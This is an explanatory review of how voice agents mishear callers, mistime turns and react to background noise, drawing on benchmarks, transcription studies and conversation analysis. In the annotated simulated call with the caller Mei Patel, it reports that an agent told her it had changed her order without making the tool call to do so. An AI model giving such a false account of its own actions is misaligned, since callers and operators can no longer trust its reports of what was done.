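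Recognisers calculate how probable each word is, so engineers could pass that uncertainty on, but it would catch only some of the errors. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) tested this in *Ask, Don't Guess*, using meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. They looked for errors that a clearer recording would have fixed, and set each detector so that 70% of its warnings were right. A simple measure of the recogniser's uncertainty caught between 4% and 19% of these errors, depending on the recordings. Their own trained detector caught between 10% and 49%.

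### From a misheard surname to a failed identity check

Suppose the agent at Fiona Marsh's surgery asks for her surname and she answers "Marsh". The line blurs the end of the word, and the recogniser gives "Marks" a probability of 45%, "Marsh" 40% and "March" 15% (invented figures). It outputs "Marks" and discards the rest. The language model calls the patient-search tool with the surname Marks and Fiona's date of birth, and the tool returns no match.

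That result doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may have misheard the surname or the date, or Fiona may be registered at another surgery. If the agent repeats its question, she will say the same word over the same line, and the recogniser may well output "Marks" again. If the agent asks her to spell it, the recogniser may transcribe "S" as "F", and a search for "Marfh" will find nobody either.

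If the agent reads the letters back before searching, Fiona can say, "No, S for sugar." The agent then has to change one letter and keep the other four. If it gets this wrong too, it may reach the surgery's limit on attempts and tell her that it can't verify her identity, so she can't move her appointment.

The rate of such failures varies widely between agents. Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems and found that, in calls without added noise or accents, callers got through the identity check 60% to 93% of the time, depending on the system. Some of the failures were calls that broke off early, and among calls that ended properly the range was 73% to 94%.

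### Collecting one value at a time

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests this step on its own. Each of its 200 tasks is a short callback about a record with a missing value, such as an email address or the name of a medicine. The agent asks for the value and enters it once, and only an exact match passes. The agent's instructions suggest checking letter by letter when unsure but let the agent decide when to do so. The simulated caller cooperates fully, spelling accurately when asked and correcting any mistake the agent reads back.

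Every task ran in three sound conditions: ordinary audio, heavy background noise with muffled or missing audio, and speech with interruptions, backchannels and restarts. Four agent set-ups completed the full set twice, once using their own judgement and once following a fixed checking procedure, for a total of 4,800 calls. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty lies in hearing and correcting the values.

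The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right in all three conditions, to the nearest whole number.

| Agent | Own judgement | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 14% | 37% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 15% | 46% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 20% | 39% |
| xAI, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 41% | 54% |

Google's agent, using its own judgement, got 51.5% of tasks right in the ordinary condition, while OpenAI's, at its highest reasoning setting, got 44.5%. Google's lead disappeared under the more demanding standard of passing in all three conditions.

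The type of value mattered more than the choice of agent. These results pool three of the agents, again using their own judgement.

| Type of value | Right in all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| Personal names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
| Properties | 18% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Coined names | 3% |
| Medicines | 2% |

A date or phone number has a fixed form, which rules out most wrong guesses, but a medicine's name can be almost any string of syllables to a listener who doesn't know it. The medicines came from a standard list of drug names, which the agents weren't given. A pharmacy could check the names its agent hears against its own stock, and might get much better results.

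Half of the values were deliberately hard, such as rare surnames and long codes with easily confused characters. The test included no human clerks, so it doesn't measure how many of these values a person would have heard correctly over the same line.

Success in the ordinary condition also varied with the caller's voice. The gap between the best and worst of five synthetic voices was 15 points for xAI's agent, 27 for OpenAI's at its highest reasoning setting and 28 for Google's. Google's agent did best with a different voice from the other two. After correction for the number of comparisons, the evidence of a difference between voices was clear only for Google's agent. None of the agents checked more often with the voice it handled worst.

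### Why checking often fails to correct the error

OpenAI's agent (at its highest reasoning setting) got 69% of fields wrong on its first attempt, compared with 65% for Google's and 42% for xAI's. OpenAI's and Google's agents checked about two-thirds of their wrong values and half of their correct ones, so they were somewhat better than chance at choosing which values to check. xAI's agent checked nearly all of its values.

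Checking a wrong value usually did not fix it. OpenAI's agent corrected 27% of the wrong values it checked, Google's 37% and xAI's 24%. The agents often insisted on the original mistake or replaced it with something the caller had never said.

Across the three agents, 10% of wrong values were corrected without any check, 26% after a read-back alone, 24% after spelling alone and 35% after both. The agents chose which values to check, so the comparison doesn't prove that using both methods caused the higher correction rate.

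By a rough calculation, OpenAI's agent would have got nearly 80% of values right if it had repaired every error it checked, even with no improvement in its initial hearing. Instead, it got 31% right at first and repaired about 12% by checking, while about 2% more were corrected without a check. The total, about 46%, is close to its measured success rate.

### Remedies and their costs

Under the fixed procedure, the agent asks for the value, has it spelled or reads it back, corrects it, gets confirmation and only then submits it. This raised success across all three conditions by 14 to 31 points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. The extra time seems worthwhile for an email address that a company will use for years, but it would be a nuisance for a phone number that the company can already see on its screen.

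More reasoning helped OpenAI's agent less than the procedure did. Moving from minimal to maximum reasoning raised its success rate from 15% to 20% when the agent used its own judgement, but lowered the rate from 45.5% to 38.5% when the agent followed the procedure.

Even with the procedure, results varied from one attempt to the next. Ray and Barres ran OpenAI's agent, at its highest reasoning setting, three times under the same ordinary conditions. Its overall success rate was almost identical, at 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0%, but 86 of the 200 tasks changed outcome at least once. The agent passed 103 tasks every time and failed only 11 every time, so few of the values were beyond its ability.

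The success rate fell with each added field, as it did with each added request in the utility test. The rates roughly matched the 77%, 59% and 46% expected for one, two and three fields if each field had an independent 77% chance of being right. With three fields, agents got 75% of the individual values right but completed only 53% of the calls.

Validating each field before moving on, and retrying any that failed, raised success on these longer calls from 64% to 82%. Ray and Barres did not separate the effect of validation from that of retrying. A company can validate a field only if it has something to check it against, and it usually has nothing for a new customer's email address. During an identity check, validating each field would also reveal which detail was wrong, which counted as a failure in the bank test.

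Parashar and colleagues tried a narrower repair, in which the system asks the speaker to repeat only the words it probably misheard. It quotes the words on either side to show which part to repeat. This cut errors by up to 24%. The method depends on the repetition coming through more clearly than the original, which a caller on a bad line can't guarantee. Repetition also can't distinguish words that sound identical, such as "Clark" and "Clarke", but spelling them out can.

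A read-back can also fail, because the agent may say the value wrongly or the recogniser may mishear the caller's answer. Bogavelli and colleagues found that agents' speech swapped letters and dropped digits when they read values aloud. Ray and Barres heard clear defects in 2% to 4% of their agents' utterances, but their simulated caller read text, so the defects could not mislead it. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a phone-based medical assistant, gives the example of a recogniser that mistakes the Spanish "sí" for the letter "C".

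### Accents, age and speech impairment

The accent gap depends heavily on the recogniser and how it is set up. Haq and colleagues divided their 90 speakers into Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British groups. In ten of the eleven recogniser set-ups, error rates for the best- and worst-served groups were within 3.3 percentage points of each other, averaged over all sound conditions. The exception was Qwen3-ASR, an open model, when it processed speech in one-second pieces to imitate live use. It got 22% of words wrong for Scottish speakers and about 13% for each of the other groups. When it received the whole recording at once, its error rate for Scottish speakers was 11%, similar to that for the other groups, so a company that tested only on complete recordings would have missed the problem.

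The "other British" group, which included Welsh, Yorkshire and Northern Irish speakers, had the least accurate tool calls in most sound conditions. Training one streaming recogniser further on British-accented bank queries narrowed the gap between groups from 2.3 to 1.5 points and reduced its overall error.

Wider comparisons show larger gaps. According to *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Whisper's large model got 19.0% of words wrong for speakers with Indian accents and 3.6% for those with Canadian accents. In the same study, the newer Qwen3-ASR made fewer errors than Whisper for both white and Black speakers, but the improvement was far larger for white speakers. Their error rate was 9.4% with Whisper and 2.8% with Qwen3-ASR, compared with 10.2% and 8.5% for Black speakers.

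Findings on older speakers are mixed. In English, the seven recognisers that Tay and colleagues tested got at most 2.9% of words wrong for speakers aged 50 and over, compared with 18–29% for children, but 50 is a low threshold for "older". *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites research that found lower accuracy for older adults than for younger ones. In one study it cites, error rates were 15–34% for healthy older adults, depending on the task, and 23–34% for people with memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

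Simulated calls use synthetic voices, which may make agents look better at understanding unusual speech than they are. In tests by Tay and colleagues, Whisper got 3.7% of words wrong with synthetic children's voices and 21.7% with real children's voices.

The largest differences are for people with dysarthria, in which nervous system damage impairs control of the muscles used for speech. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people. The leading services got 1–2% of words wrong for mildly affected speakers, but every service got more than 51% wrong for severely affected speakers. General-purpose language models that accept audio did no better than ordinary recognisers.

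Only four of the eight speakers had severe dysarthria, so the figure could change with a larger group. But a spelling procedure is unlikely to help when the recogniser gets half the words wrong, because the recogniser will also get letters and corrections wrong. These callers need a keypad, a text channel or a person.

Many speakers try to adapt to the software. In a survey in four parts of the United States, *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) found that 71% of respondents slowed down when a system failed to recognise their speech. About a quarter imitated the assistant's way of speaking, and a fifth asked someone else to talk to it. Slowing down might backfire on a phone call, because the agent may mistake a longer pause for the end of the caller's turn.

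### Words that nobody said

Recognisers can also produce words when nobody is speaking. Whisper generates its transcript one piece at a time, much as a language model does, and the same part of the model estimates whether there was any speech. Given only noise, it may produce a fluent phrase. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that certain phrases recurred, and compiled a list for removing them from transcripts. On a call, such a filter could also delete a caller's real "thank you".

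How often Whisper invents text depends on the sounds in the recording. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found that its large model wrote text for 44% of one set of environmental sounds and 76% of a set of city sounds. These clips contained no speech, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary calls. Earlier research that they cite found invented content in about 1% of transcripts of actual speech, more often when the recordings had long pauses.

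Some newer recognisers avoid the fault. Mansoor and colleagues played ten clips of silence or background noise to several versions of Whisper. OpenAI's older hosted version produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching", while its newer streaming version produced none.

Speech recognisers can also invent words in the middle of a caller's turn. Tay and colleagues inserted bursts of noise, each less than half a second long, into recordings of English conversation. The average error rate across seven recognisers rose from 20% to 88%. When they did the same to sentences read aloud, it rose only from about 4% to 7%, so the danger may be greater in natural speech. They also cut off recordings partway through a sentence, and some recognisers added an ending the speaker never said. An agent that stops listening too soon could therefore act on words the recogniser invented.

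A common remedy is to discard audio that a voice activity detector classes as silence, before the recogniser receives it. With Silero, a popular detector, Whisper wrote no text for any of Mansoor and colleagues' ten clips without speech. But its error on whispered speech rose from 10% to 51%, because Silero discarded much of what the speaker had said. With another detector, TEN, the error was 11%, but Whisper still wrote text for two of the ten clips without speech.

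Changes inside the recogniser involve a similar compromise. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted Whisper's internal signals and cut the rate of invented text on their clips without speech from 87% to 27%, but lost a little accuracy on real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method cut the rate from 44% to 8% on their environmental sounds, but also rejected between 0.4% and 10% of clips that contained speech, depending on the model size and the recordings.

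## Experiments on timing: interruptions, silences and background voices

Bad timing can spoil a call even when the recogniser gets every word right. The agent may start talking while the caller is still reading out a number, or stop mid-sentence because somebody coughed.

### How people time their turns

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) uses recordings of everyday talk to work out the rules people follow when taking turns. A turn consists of units such as words, phrases or sentences, and listeners can usually tell roughly where the current unit will end. By then the speaker may have chosen who talks next, for instance by asking someone a question. If not, anyone may start, and the first to do so gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on. These rules fit the recordings, in which people mostly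 talk one at a time, overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker involve little or no gap.

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) studied conversation in ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid both overlap and silence. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap after a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

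Listeners must usually predict the end of a turn and plan their reply while the other person is still talking, because waiting for silence would take too long. According to Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, it takes about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence, because some consonants contain silences almost that long. Choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350. Someone who merely reacted to silence would therefore need about 550 milliseconds for even the simplest answer, yet 70–82% of speaker changes happen within 500. Preparing a single new word takes 600 or more. In one experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe, listeners' brain activity showed signs of preparation about 1.2 seconds before the end of a predictable turn.

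Heldner and Edlund, two speech researchers, object that 41–45% of gaps are longer than 200 milliseconds, so some speakers could be reacting to the silence or to the intonation just before it. Levinson and Torreira accept that people sometimes do this, but the timing makes this unlikely for most replies.

Their own analysis of 38 hours of American phone calls is more relevant to voice agents. Both people were talking at once only 3.8% of the time, but 30% of speaker changes involved some overlap. Of 200 overlaps they examined, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. If callers talk to an agent as they talk to people, much of what they say while it is speaking will not be an attempt to interrupt.

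Silence can also carry meaning. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers. In one recorded phone call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not." A caller who asks a voice agent for a Friday appointment could likewise assume the answer is no while the agent is still searching the diary.

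### Waiting for silence

*Everything Counts* (2025) explains that endpointing usually relies on a timer that ends the caller's turn after a set length of silence. The default in OpenAI's software is 500 milliseconds, and its documentation page *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection* warns that at lower values the agent may jump in on short pauses. *Voice activity detection*, a guide from the AI model host Together AI, suggests 1,000 milliseconds for phone calls to avoid splitting sentences at the speaker's pauses.

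No single setting works well, because people's pauses within a turn are often as long as the gaps between turns. The rules that Sacks and colleagues described help explain this: a speaker who pauses at a possible ending carries on only if nobody else has started, so these pauses tend to be longer than the usual gap. Levinson and Torreira cite measurements in which they were about 140 milliseconds longer on average. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) found that the two kinds of silence overlapped almost completely in length in its test conversations. It gives the example of a caller who pauses after six digits of a ten-digit number, when a human listener would know that four are missing but a timer detects only the silence.

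Small error rates add up over a call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent replies after 0.7 seconds of silence, that 3% of a caller's pauses last longer than that, and that the caller pauses 15 times. The chance that the agent never interrupts is 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%, so it interrupts at least once in about 37% of calls. If the agent waited 1.2 seconds and only 1% of pauses were longer, it would interrupt in about 14% of calls. But every reply would come half a second later, which adds ten seconds to a call with 20 replies.

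The calculation assumes that each pause is independent, but someone reading from a letter or speaking a second language may repeatedly pause too long, while other callers never do. At the same overall rate of cut-offs, fewer calls would then contain one, but the affected callers would be cut off several times.

Measured pauses suggest that 3% is optimistic. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) simulated endpointing on recordings of Turkish speech. The median pause within a turn lasted half a second, but some pauses were so much longer that a timer had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of pauses. Even at that rate, about four in five calls with 15 pauses would have at least one interruption.

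### Predicting the end of a turn

Some agents use the caller's words as well as the silence to decide whether the caller has finished. OpenAI's *Server events* describes a setting in which a model estimates how likely this is, and the agent waits longer when the estimate is low, for instance after a trailing "uhhm". The Turkish study tested a similar method. After a short silence, a model used the transcript to classify the turn as complete or incomplete. If it was complete, the agent replied at once. Otherwise, the agent waited for a longer timeout. At the same 10% interruption rate, the agent replied about a tenth of a second sooner than with the plain timer. The difference was statistically clear but would be hard for a caller to notice.

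*The Trade-off Was in the Labels* instead trains the speech recogniser to mark the end of a turn as it transcribes. In the paper's example of a dictated number, the recogniser did not mark an end at either pause, then marked one 0.42 seconds after the last digit. A timer could not do both at any setting, though this is a single example chosen by the system's developers.

Researchers score these systems in a way that favors late replies over interruptions. In *Less can be More* (2026), a detector must remain confident for 320 milliseconds before its decision counts. A decision more than 50 milliseconds before the true end of the turn is a false alarm, while a decision after the end is correct, even if it is slow. The paper also counts repeated false alarms in the same utterance, since an agent that interrupts three times is worse than one that interrupts once.

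*TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems on several types of conversation. The best, voice activity projection, predicts who will be speaking over the next moments. It detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. An agent that relied on it would need a backup timer for the endings it missed, and callers would hear a longer silence whenever the timer was used. The system also detected 94.5% of interruptions, but it took about a second, and the agent would keep talking in the meantime. False alarms about interruptions were most common in casual conversation, where people use many backchannels such as "mm-hm".

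A full-duplex model can make these decisions continuously because it keeps listening while it talks. It still has to distinguish a pause from an ending, and an "mm-hmm" from an objection. Testers can't inspect these decisions directly, so they play speech to the model and observe how it responds. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes one such test, Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0, which counts how often a model takes the turn. The model should take it when the speaker finishes or interrupts, and hold back when the speaker pauses or is talking at length and needs at most a backchannel. A model that never spoke would do perfectly at holding back and fail completely at taking the turn, so neither result is very informative alone.

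### Four measures of an agent's timing

Ray and colleagues recorded when each side started and stopped talking in their simulated calls, and calculated four measures:

- Latency is the average of two times: how long the agent takes to reply, and how long it takes to stop when the caller interrupts.
- Responsiveness is the average of two percentages: caller turns that get a reply, and caller interruptions after which the agent stops within two seconds.
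- The interruption rate is the number of times the agent starts talking over the caller, per 100 caller turns. It can exceed 100%.
- Selectivity is the average share of backchannels, coughs and similar noises, and remarks to other people that the agent correctly ignores.

The table gives the results for calls with noise, varied accents and lively turn-taking.

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
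| Latency | 1.14 s | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
| Responsiveness | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| Interruption rate | 21% | 14% | 84% |
| Selectivity | 54% | 6% | 57% |

The paper's text lists Google's agent as having the lowest interruption rate, but its table shows a lower rate for OpenAI's. These summary scores also combine quite different behaviours, so the next table shows how often each agent did the right thing.

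| What the caller does | Right response | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes a turn | Reply | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| Interrupts | Stop talking | 56% | 100% | 75% |
| Gives a backchannel | Keep talking | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Coughs, sneezes or sniffs | Ignore it | 34% | 5% | 58% |
| Speaks to someone else | Ignore it | 45% | 10% | 21% |

OpenAI's agent stopped for nearly every sound, so it scored perfectly on interruptions and close to zero on backchannels. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that it could recognise an interruption. Google's agent left 19% of the caller's turns unanswered, compared with 4% on clean calls, and kept talking through 44% of interruptions. Its score for responsiveness was 69%, which the paper wrongly takes to mean that it ignored nearly a third of the caller's turns.

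xAI's agent appears to have been better at telling a backchannel from an interruption, but the scoring may flatter it. The test allowed two seconds for the agent to stop after an interruption, and counted a wrongful stop after a backchannel only if it came within one second. When xAI's agent yielded to an interruption, it took 1.15 seconds on average. If it was equally slow to stop for an "mm-hmm", many of those stops came too late to count against it.

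The same agent talked over callers 44 times per 100 turns even on clean calls, so noise was only part of the cause. It also replied fastest, at 1.15 seconds on realistic calls compared with about 1.4 for the other two. This fits the trade-off between speed and interruptions, although three agents are too few to establish it. Despite the interruptions, it completed slightly more tasks than the other two, but the simulated caller was more patient than most people.

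Newer agents still do not match human timing. In the September utility test in *VAmoS Part Deux*, the median wait for a reply ranged from 1.6 seconds for OpenAI's full-duplex GPT-Live-1 to 5.3 seconds for a cascade built from openly available models. Faster agents did not reliably complete more calls. The agent that completed the most had a longer median wait (2.6 seconds) than the one that completed the fewest (2.0 seconds).

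The effect of a stop also depends on what the agent does next. Stopping for an "mm-hmm" matters little if the agent picks up the sentence where it left off. In their freight calls, Popoca Moran and colleagues therefore checked whether the agent continued, repeated itself, said something new or treated the sound as an answer. The last is the most dangerous, as in the call where an "Ok" led to a deal at the wrong price. They also checked for stops when they played no sound, because an agent may pause on its own. Without this control, they would have attributed those pauses to the caller's "mm-hmm".

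### A simulated call, moment by moment

Ray and colleagues published an annotated call that shows how several of these errors can combine. In the three-minute call, a simulated customer named Mei Patel rings a shop from a busy street, and Google's agent answers. She wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and to correct the address on her profile and orders.

Three seconds into the caller's explanation, the agent says "Hello!" over her, and ten seconds later it breaks in again to say it can help. It searches for her account under an email address she never gave. When that fails, it asks for her details, and she says she doesn't remember her email. The agent keeps talking. She starts to spell her name, but the agent confirms "M E I" when she has reached only the first letter of her surname, and she has to give the rest separately. The agent takes a minute to find her account.

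The agent asks which problem she wants to deal with first. She answers "Jigsaw first" over its last word, and it stops as it should, but then stays silent for five seconds until she speaks again. Soon afterwards she says "Give me a moment" to someone beside her. The agent responds as if she were speaking to it and tells her to take her time, which cuts off her answer to its question about the puzzle. It correctly keeps talking through her one backchannel.

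The most damaging silence comes two minutes into the call. The agent offers to exchange the jigsaw for a 500-piece one, and the customer says "Yes, please." It doesn't reply. After five seconds she moves on to her address, and the agent never makes the exchange. The record doesn't show whether it missed her answer or lost track of the request. A prompt "I've done that" would have been easy to check, but the agent said nothing she could correct.

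The agent does update the address on her profile. When she asks about her orders, it offers to change one of them. She agrees, and it tells her that it has made the change, although it has not made the tool call to do so. This false report follows an orderly exchange, so bad timing doesn't explain it. She thanks the agent and hangs up with one of the four required changes made.

### Hesitations recorded from people

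The simulated callers in that test had synthetic voices. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 recordings of 12 people, some of them non-native English speakers. The speakers acted out requests such as booking a flight, with fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and corrections. Each recording ended with 30 seconds of the speaker's real background sound, because the sudden digital silence after an ordinary recording would make the end of the turn too easy to detect.

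Six systems received the recordings and had to make the right tool calls. The early-start rate is the share of answered recordings in which the agent spoke before the speaker had finished. The wait is the average time from the end of the request to the useful part of the reply, ignoring phrases like "Let me check on that."

| System | Replied | Early starts | Wait | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
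| OpenAI, GPT-Realtime | 96% | 13.5% | 6.89 s | 60% |
| Google, Gemini Live 2.5 | 92% | 14.1% | 7.26 s | 49% |
| Google, Gemini Live 3.1 | 78% | 19.2% | 4.25 s | 54% |
| xAI, Grok | 94% | 25.5% | 6.65 s | 43% |
| Ultravox | 96% | 47.9% | 8.40 s | 41% |
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 100% | 33.0% | 10.12 s | 45% |

The top two are effectively tied on early starts, with 13 recordings each. The cascade began a third of its replies before the speaker had finished, yet took ten seconds on average to give the answer. Ultravox, a speech model with openly available weights, opened 88% of its replies with a filler phrase. This is meant to make the wait feel shorter, but the phrase often overlapped with the speaker's words.

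OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's agents rank in the same order here as in Ray and colleagues' test, which used the same or closely related models. But the figure for xAI's agent was 25.5% in one test and 84% in the other, presumably in part because Lin and colleagues counted at most one early start per recording, while a simulated caller could face several in a single turn. So the ranking seems fairly solid, but neither figure shows how often a company's own callers would be interrupted.

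Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the recordings. None of these were easy requests, and 14 were among the hardest. In 19 of the 22 cases, it had made tool calls. On a live call, a caller who heard nothing might ring back and ask again for something the agent had already done.

Requests in which the speaker changed a detail were hard for every system. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of them and the cascade 18%. In one recording, the speaker asks for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changes the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. GPT-Realtime made its first tool call 2.6 seconds after the speaker had finished, and used the right city and date. Gemini Live 3.1 made its call 2.3 seconds before the speaker had finished, and searched for Rome. The cascade also searched for Rome, because its recogniser had finalised its transcript before the speaker made the correction.

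Early tool calls and early speech are separate faults. Grok made a tool call before the speaker had finished in 42% of cases, more than any other system, but spoke early much less often than Ultravox. An early search does little harm if the agent repeats it after a correction, but an early booking or payment may be impossible to undo. It would therefore make sense for an agent to look things up early but wait for confirmation that the speaker has finished before it changes anything.

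Only about 20 recordings contained each type of hesitation, so one result moves a score by about five points. The speakers mostly used the built-in microphones of everyday devices instead of phone lines. Because their speech was recorded in advance, they couldn't fall silent or start again when an agent talked over them. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released newer voice models.

### Street noise, cafés and television

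An agent that reacts to every sound has the most trouble when the background includes other people's speech. The utility test in *VAmoS Part Deux* played one of four backgrounds behind its simulated callers. Each of the 14 agents handled 75 calls with each background, though the testers later excluded a few calls.

| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
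| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The small advantage of street noise over silence could be due to chance, but the drop with television is much too large to be. Nine of the 14 agents completed fewer than 5% of the calls with television, and xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-Live did best.

Loudness is unlikely to explain the television's effect. The testers set every background to 0.3% of the energy of a reference voice, or about 25 decibels quieter. Because that level is an average, the television would have been more prominent whenever the caller spoke softly or paused, but street noise at the same setting did no measurable damage. Unlike street noise, a television produces clear speech, and the call records show agents answering the broadcast or cancelling their own replies because of it.

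Both errors follow from the way a simple detector works. While the newsreader talks, the detector finds no silence, so it doesn't register the end of the caller's turn. During gaps in the recording, the agent would reply to whatever it had heard, including the news. When the broadcast resumed, the agent would treat it as the caller interrupting and stop talking. Café chatter may have caused less disruption because the voices blur together.

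The testers' settings may have worsened the results. They used OpenAI's older Realtime models with a plain speech detector and no noise reduction, and switched off noise removal in the agent built on Vapi. They tested each company's product in only one configuration, and better tuning could change its score. However, noise removal might not have helped in the television calls, since ordinary suppression keeps every voice. The television result also rests on a single recording of a technology news programme.

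Ray and colleagues played background noise louder, at about 15 decibels below the caller's voice, but found a much smaller effect, an average loss of four percentage points. They reported one figure for all their backgrounds, which included television news, traffic and general chatter. If television was as damaging there as in the utility test, averaging those calls with ones that had harmless traffic noise would have hidden most of the loss.

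## Close study of recorded talk: when an agent seems rude

An agent that stops talking for a cough or answers a newsreader in the background has made a technical error, but the caller may think it rude. Timing measurements count such errors but don't record how people react to them. Conversation analysis, which grew out of the work of Sacks and colleagues on turn-taking, studies those reactions.

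### How conversation analysis works

Analysts record people talking and transcribe short stretches in great detail. In the usual notation, a number in brackets gives the length of a silence to a tenth of a second, a hyphen marks a word the speaker broke off, and small raised circles surround quiet speech. Transcripts of video also show where people look and how they move.

The analysts then go through the transcript turn by turn and ask how each party treats what the other has just done. If someone says "It's cold in here" and the listener shuts the window, the listener has treated the remark as a request. The analysts use that response as evidence, so they don't have to guess what the speaker meant or rely on what people remember afterwards. Several analysts usually watch the same extract together and challenge each other's interpretations.

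*Everything Counts* applies this method to people talking with machines. It draws on 100 conversations between museum visitors and a humanoid robot called Pepper, recorded in France in 2022, and 11 conversations with ChatGPT's voice mode, recorded in Brittany in 2025 as part of a study of how older adults use voice agents. All the conversations were in French, and none was a phone call. Pepper waited for silence before it replied, and OpenAI's developer documentation suggests that ChatGPT's voice mode did too.

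### Five cut-offs in one newspaper article

In one extract, a woman the study calls Emma uses a voice agent for the first time. She has no central vision, so she points her phone's camera at a newspaper article, a mayor's New Year message, for the agent to read out. She makes small responses while listening, as people do. Five times, the agent starts its next sentence and breaks off.

| Emma's response | What the agent was saying when it stopped | Silence | How it resumed |
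|---|---|---|---|
| "Oui" (yes) | "I see that the text-" | 1.0 s | "Exactly!", then a summary |
| "D'accord" (all right) | "and mentions the firs-" | 1.1 s | "Yes!", then more summary |
| "Okay" | "Dear citiz-" | 2.7 s | Reads the article |
| "Tout à fait" (absolutely) | "Do you want me to-" | 1.5 s | "Perfect", then a summary |
| "Voilà" (there you go) | "Dear-" | 1.0 s | "I continue", then reads the article |

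Emma's responses would have been polite in a conversation between two people. She spoke at points where the agent might have finished, and most of her responses invited it to go on. But the software treated each one as a full turn that needed an answer. The software took a moment to react, so the agent had already begun its next sentence when it stopped. Once, Emma whispered "oui" and the agent kept talking, probably because it had not detected her voice.

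Emma laughed after the fourth cut-off. After the fifth, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue. In the remaining minutes she made no more of the responses that had been stopping the agent, and it did not cut itself off again. The study interprets the click as the sort of sound people make at their own slip of the tongue, which would mean she had realised her responses were stopping the agent. She may also have been annoyed with it, or she may have had less reason to respond once it was reading the article as she had asked.

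The agent treats any speech it detects as addressed to it and in need of a reply, an underlying problem the study calls the "omnirelevance of speech". Pepper had the same fault. After exchanging goodbyes with the robot, one visitor said "salut", which can mean "bye" or "hi", and Pepper answered "hello".

People who knew about the problem worked around it. In a card game, one player asked ChatGPT how many cards to deal, and another gave him a different answer by holding up three fingers and silently mouthing "trois". A phone caller can cover the microphone to speak to someone else, but has no easy way to tell what the agent has heard. Pepper's screen at least displayed the words the robot had recognised.

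Emma's extract shows how the trouble unfolded, including the delay that kept her from seeing its cause, but not how common such trouble is. Her conversation had five cut-offs, and the other ten conversations with ChatGPT may have had more or none. The study includes a warning against generalising from single extracts. OpenAI has since released a full-duplex model, and researchers would need new recordings to find out whether people still need to hold back their "mm-hmm".

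Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI and human users interact?*, analysed a larger collection of 200 real calls to Korea Telecom's voice agent from the first half of 2022. The company supplied 100 calls it considered successes and 100 it considered failures, so the sample can't provide a failure rate either, but it can show how callers behaved. The agent opened by suggesting a way to phrase a request, but only 10% of callers followed the suggestion. Just over half answered with bare keywords, which might sound curt to a human clerk, and 12% said nothing. The pattern was much the same in successful and failed calls.

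### Timing that seems rude

Callers who describe an agent as rude may be objecting to its timing, to words or a tone that don't suit their situation, or to an actual insult. These problems have different technical causes.

An agent can seem rude because of bad timing, even when its words are polite. It may interrupt because it mistook a pause for the end of the caller's turn, or fall silent while it waits for a tool to respond. It can also seem to ignore an answer if the caller spoke when the software wasn't accepting speech.

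Kind wording doesn't make up for interruptions. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) asked people about a spoken AI counsellor in virtual reality that was designed to be empathetic. One participant complained that it "started talking while I paused to think", and another reported being "cut-off mid sentence multiple times".

Few experiments have tested how timing affects people in live conversation. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) had 39 native English speakers discuss ethical dilemmas with a robot head, for seven minutes with each of two systems. The standard system waited for silence before replying and could not be interrupted, and a red light showed when it wasn't listening. The new system used the speaker's words and voice to predict when a turn would end, and it stopped talking if the speaker interrupted.

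Participants then played back the audio and marked each point where they felt the robot had not let them speak. They marked 16.6% of the standard system's turns and 6.9% of the new system's. The new system also replied sooner, after a median of 1.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Participants rated it as more fluent and less likely to interrupt, and 27 of the 39 preferred it.

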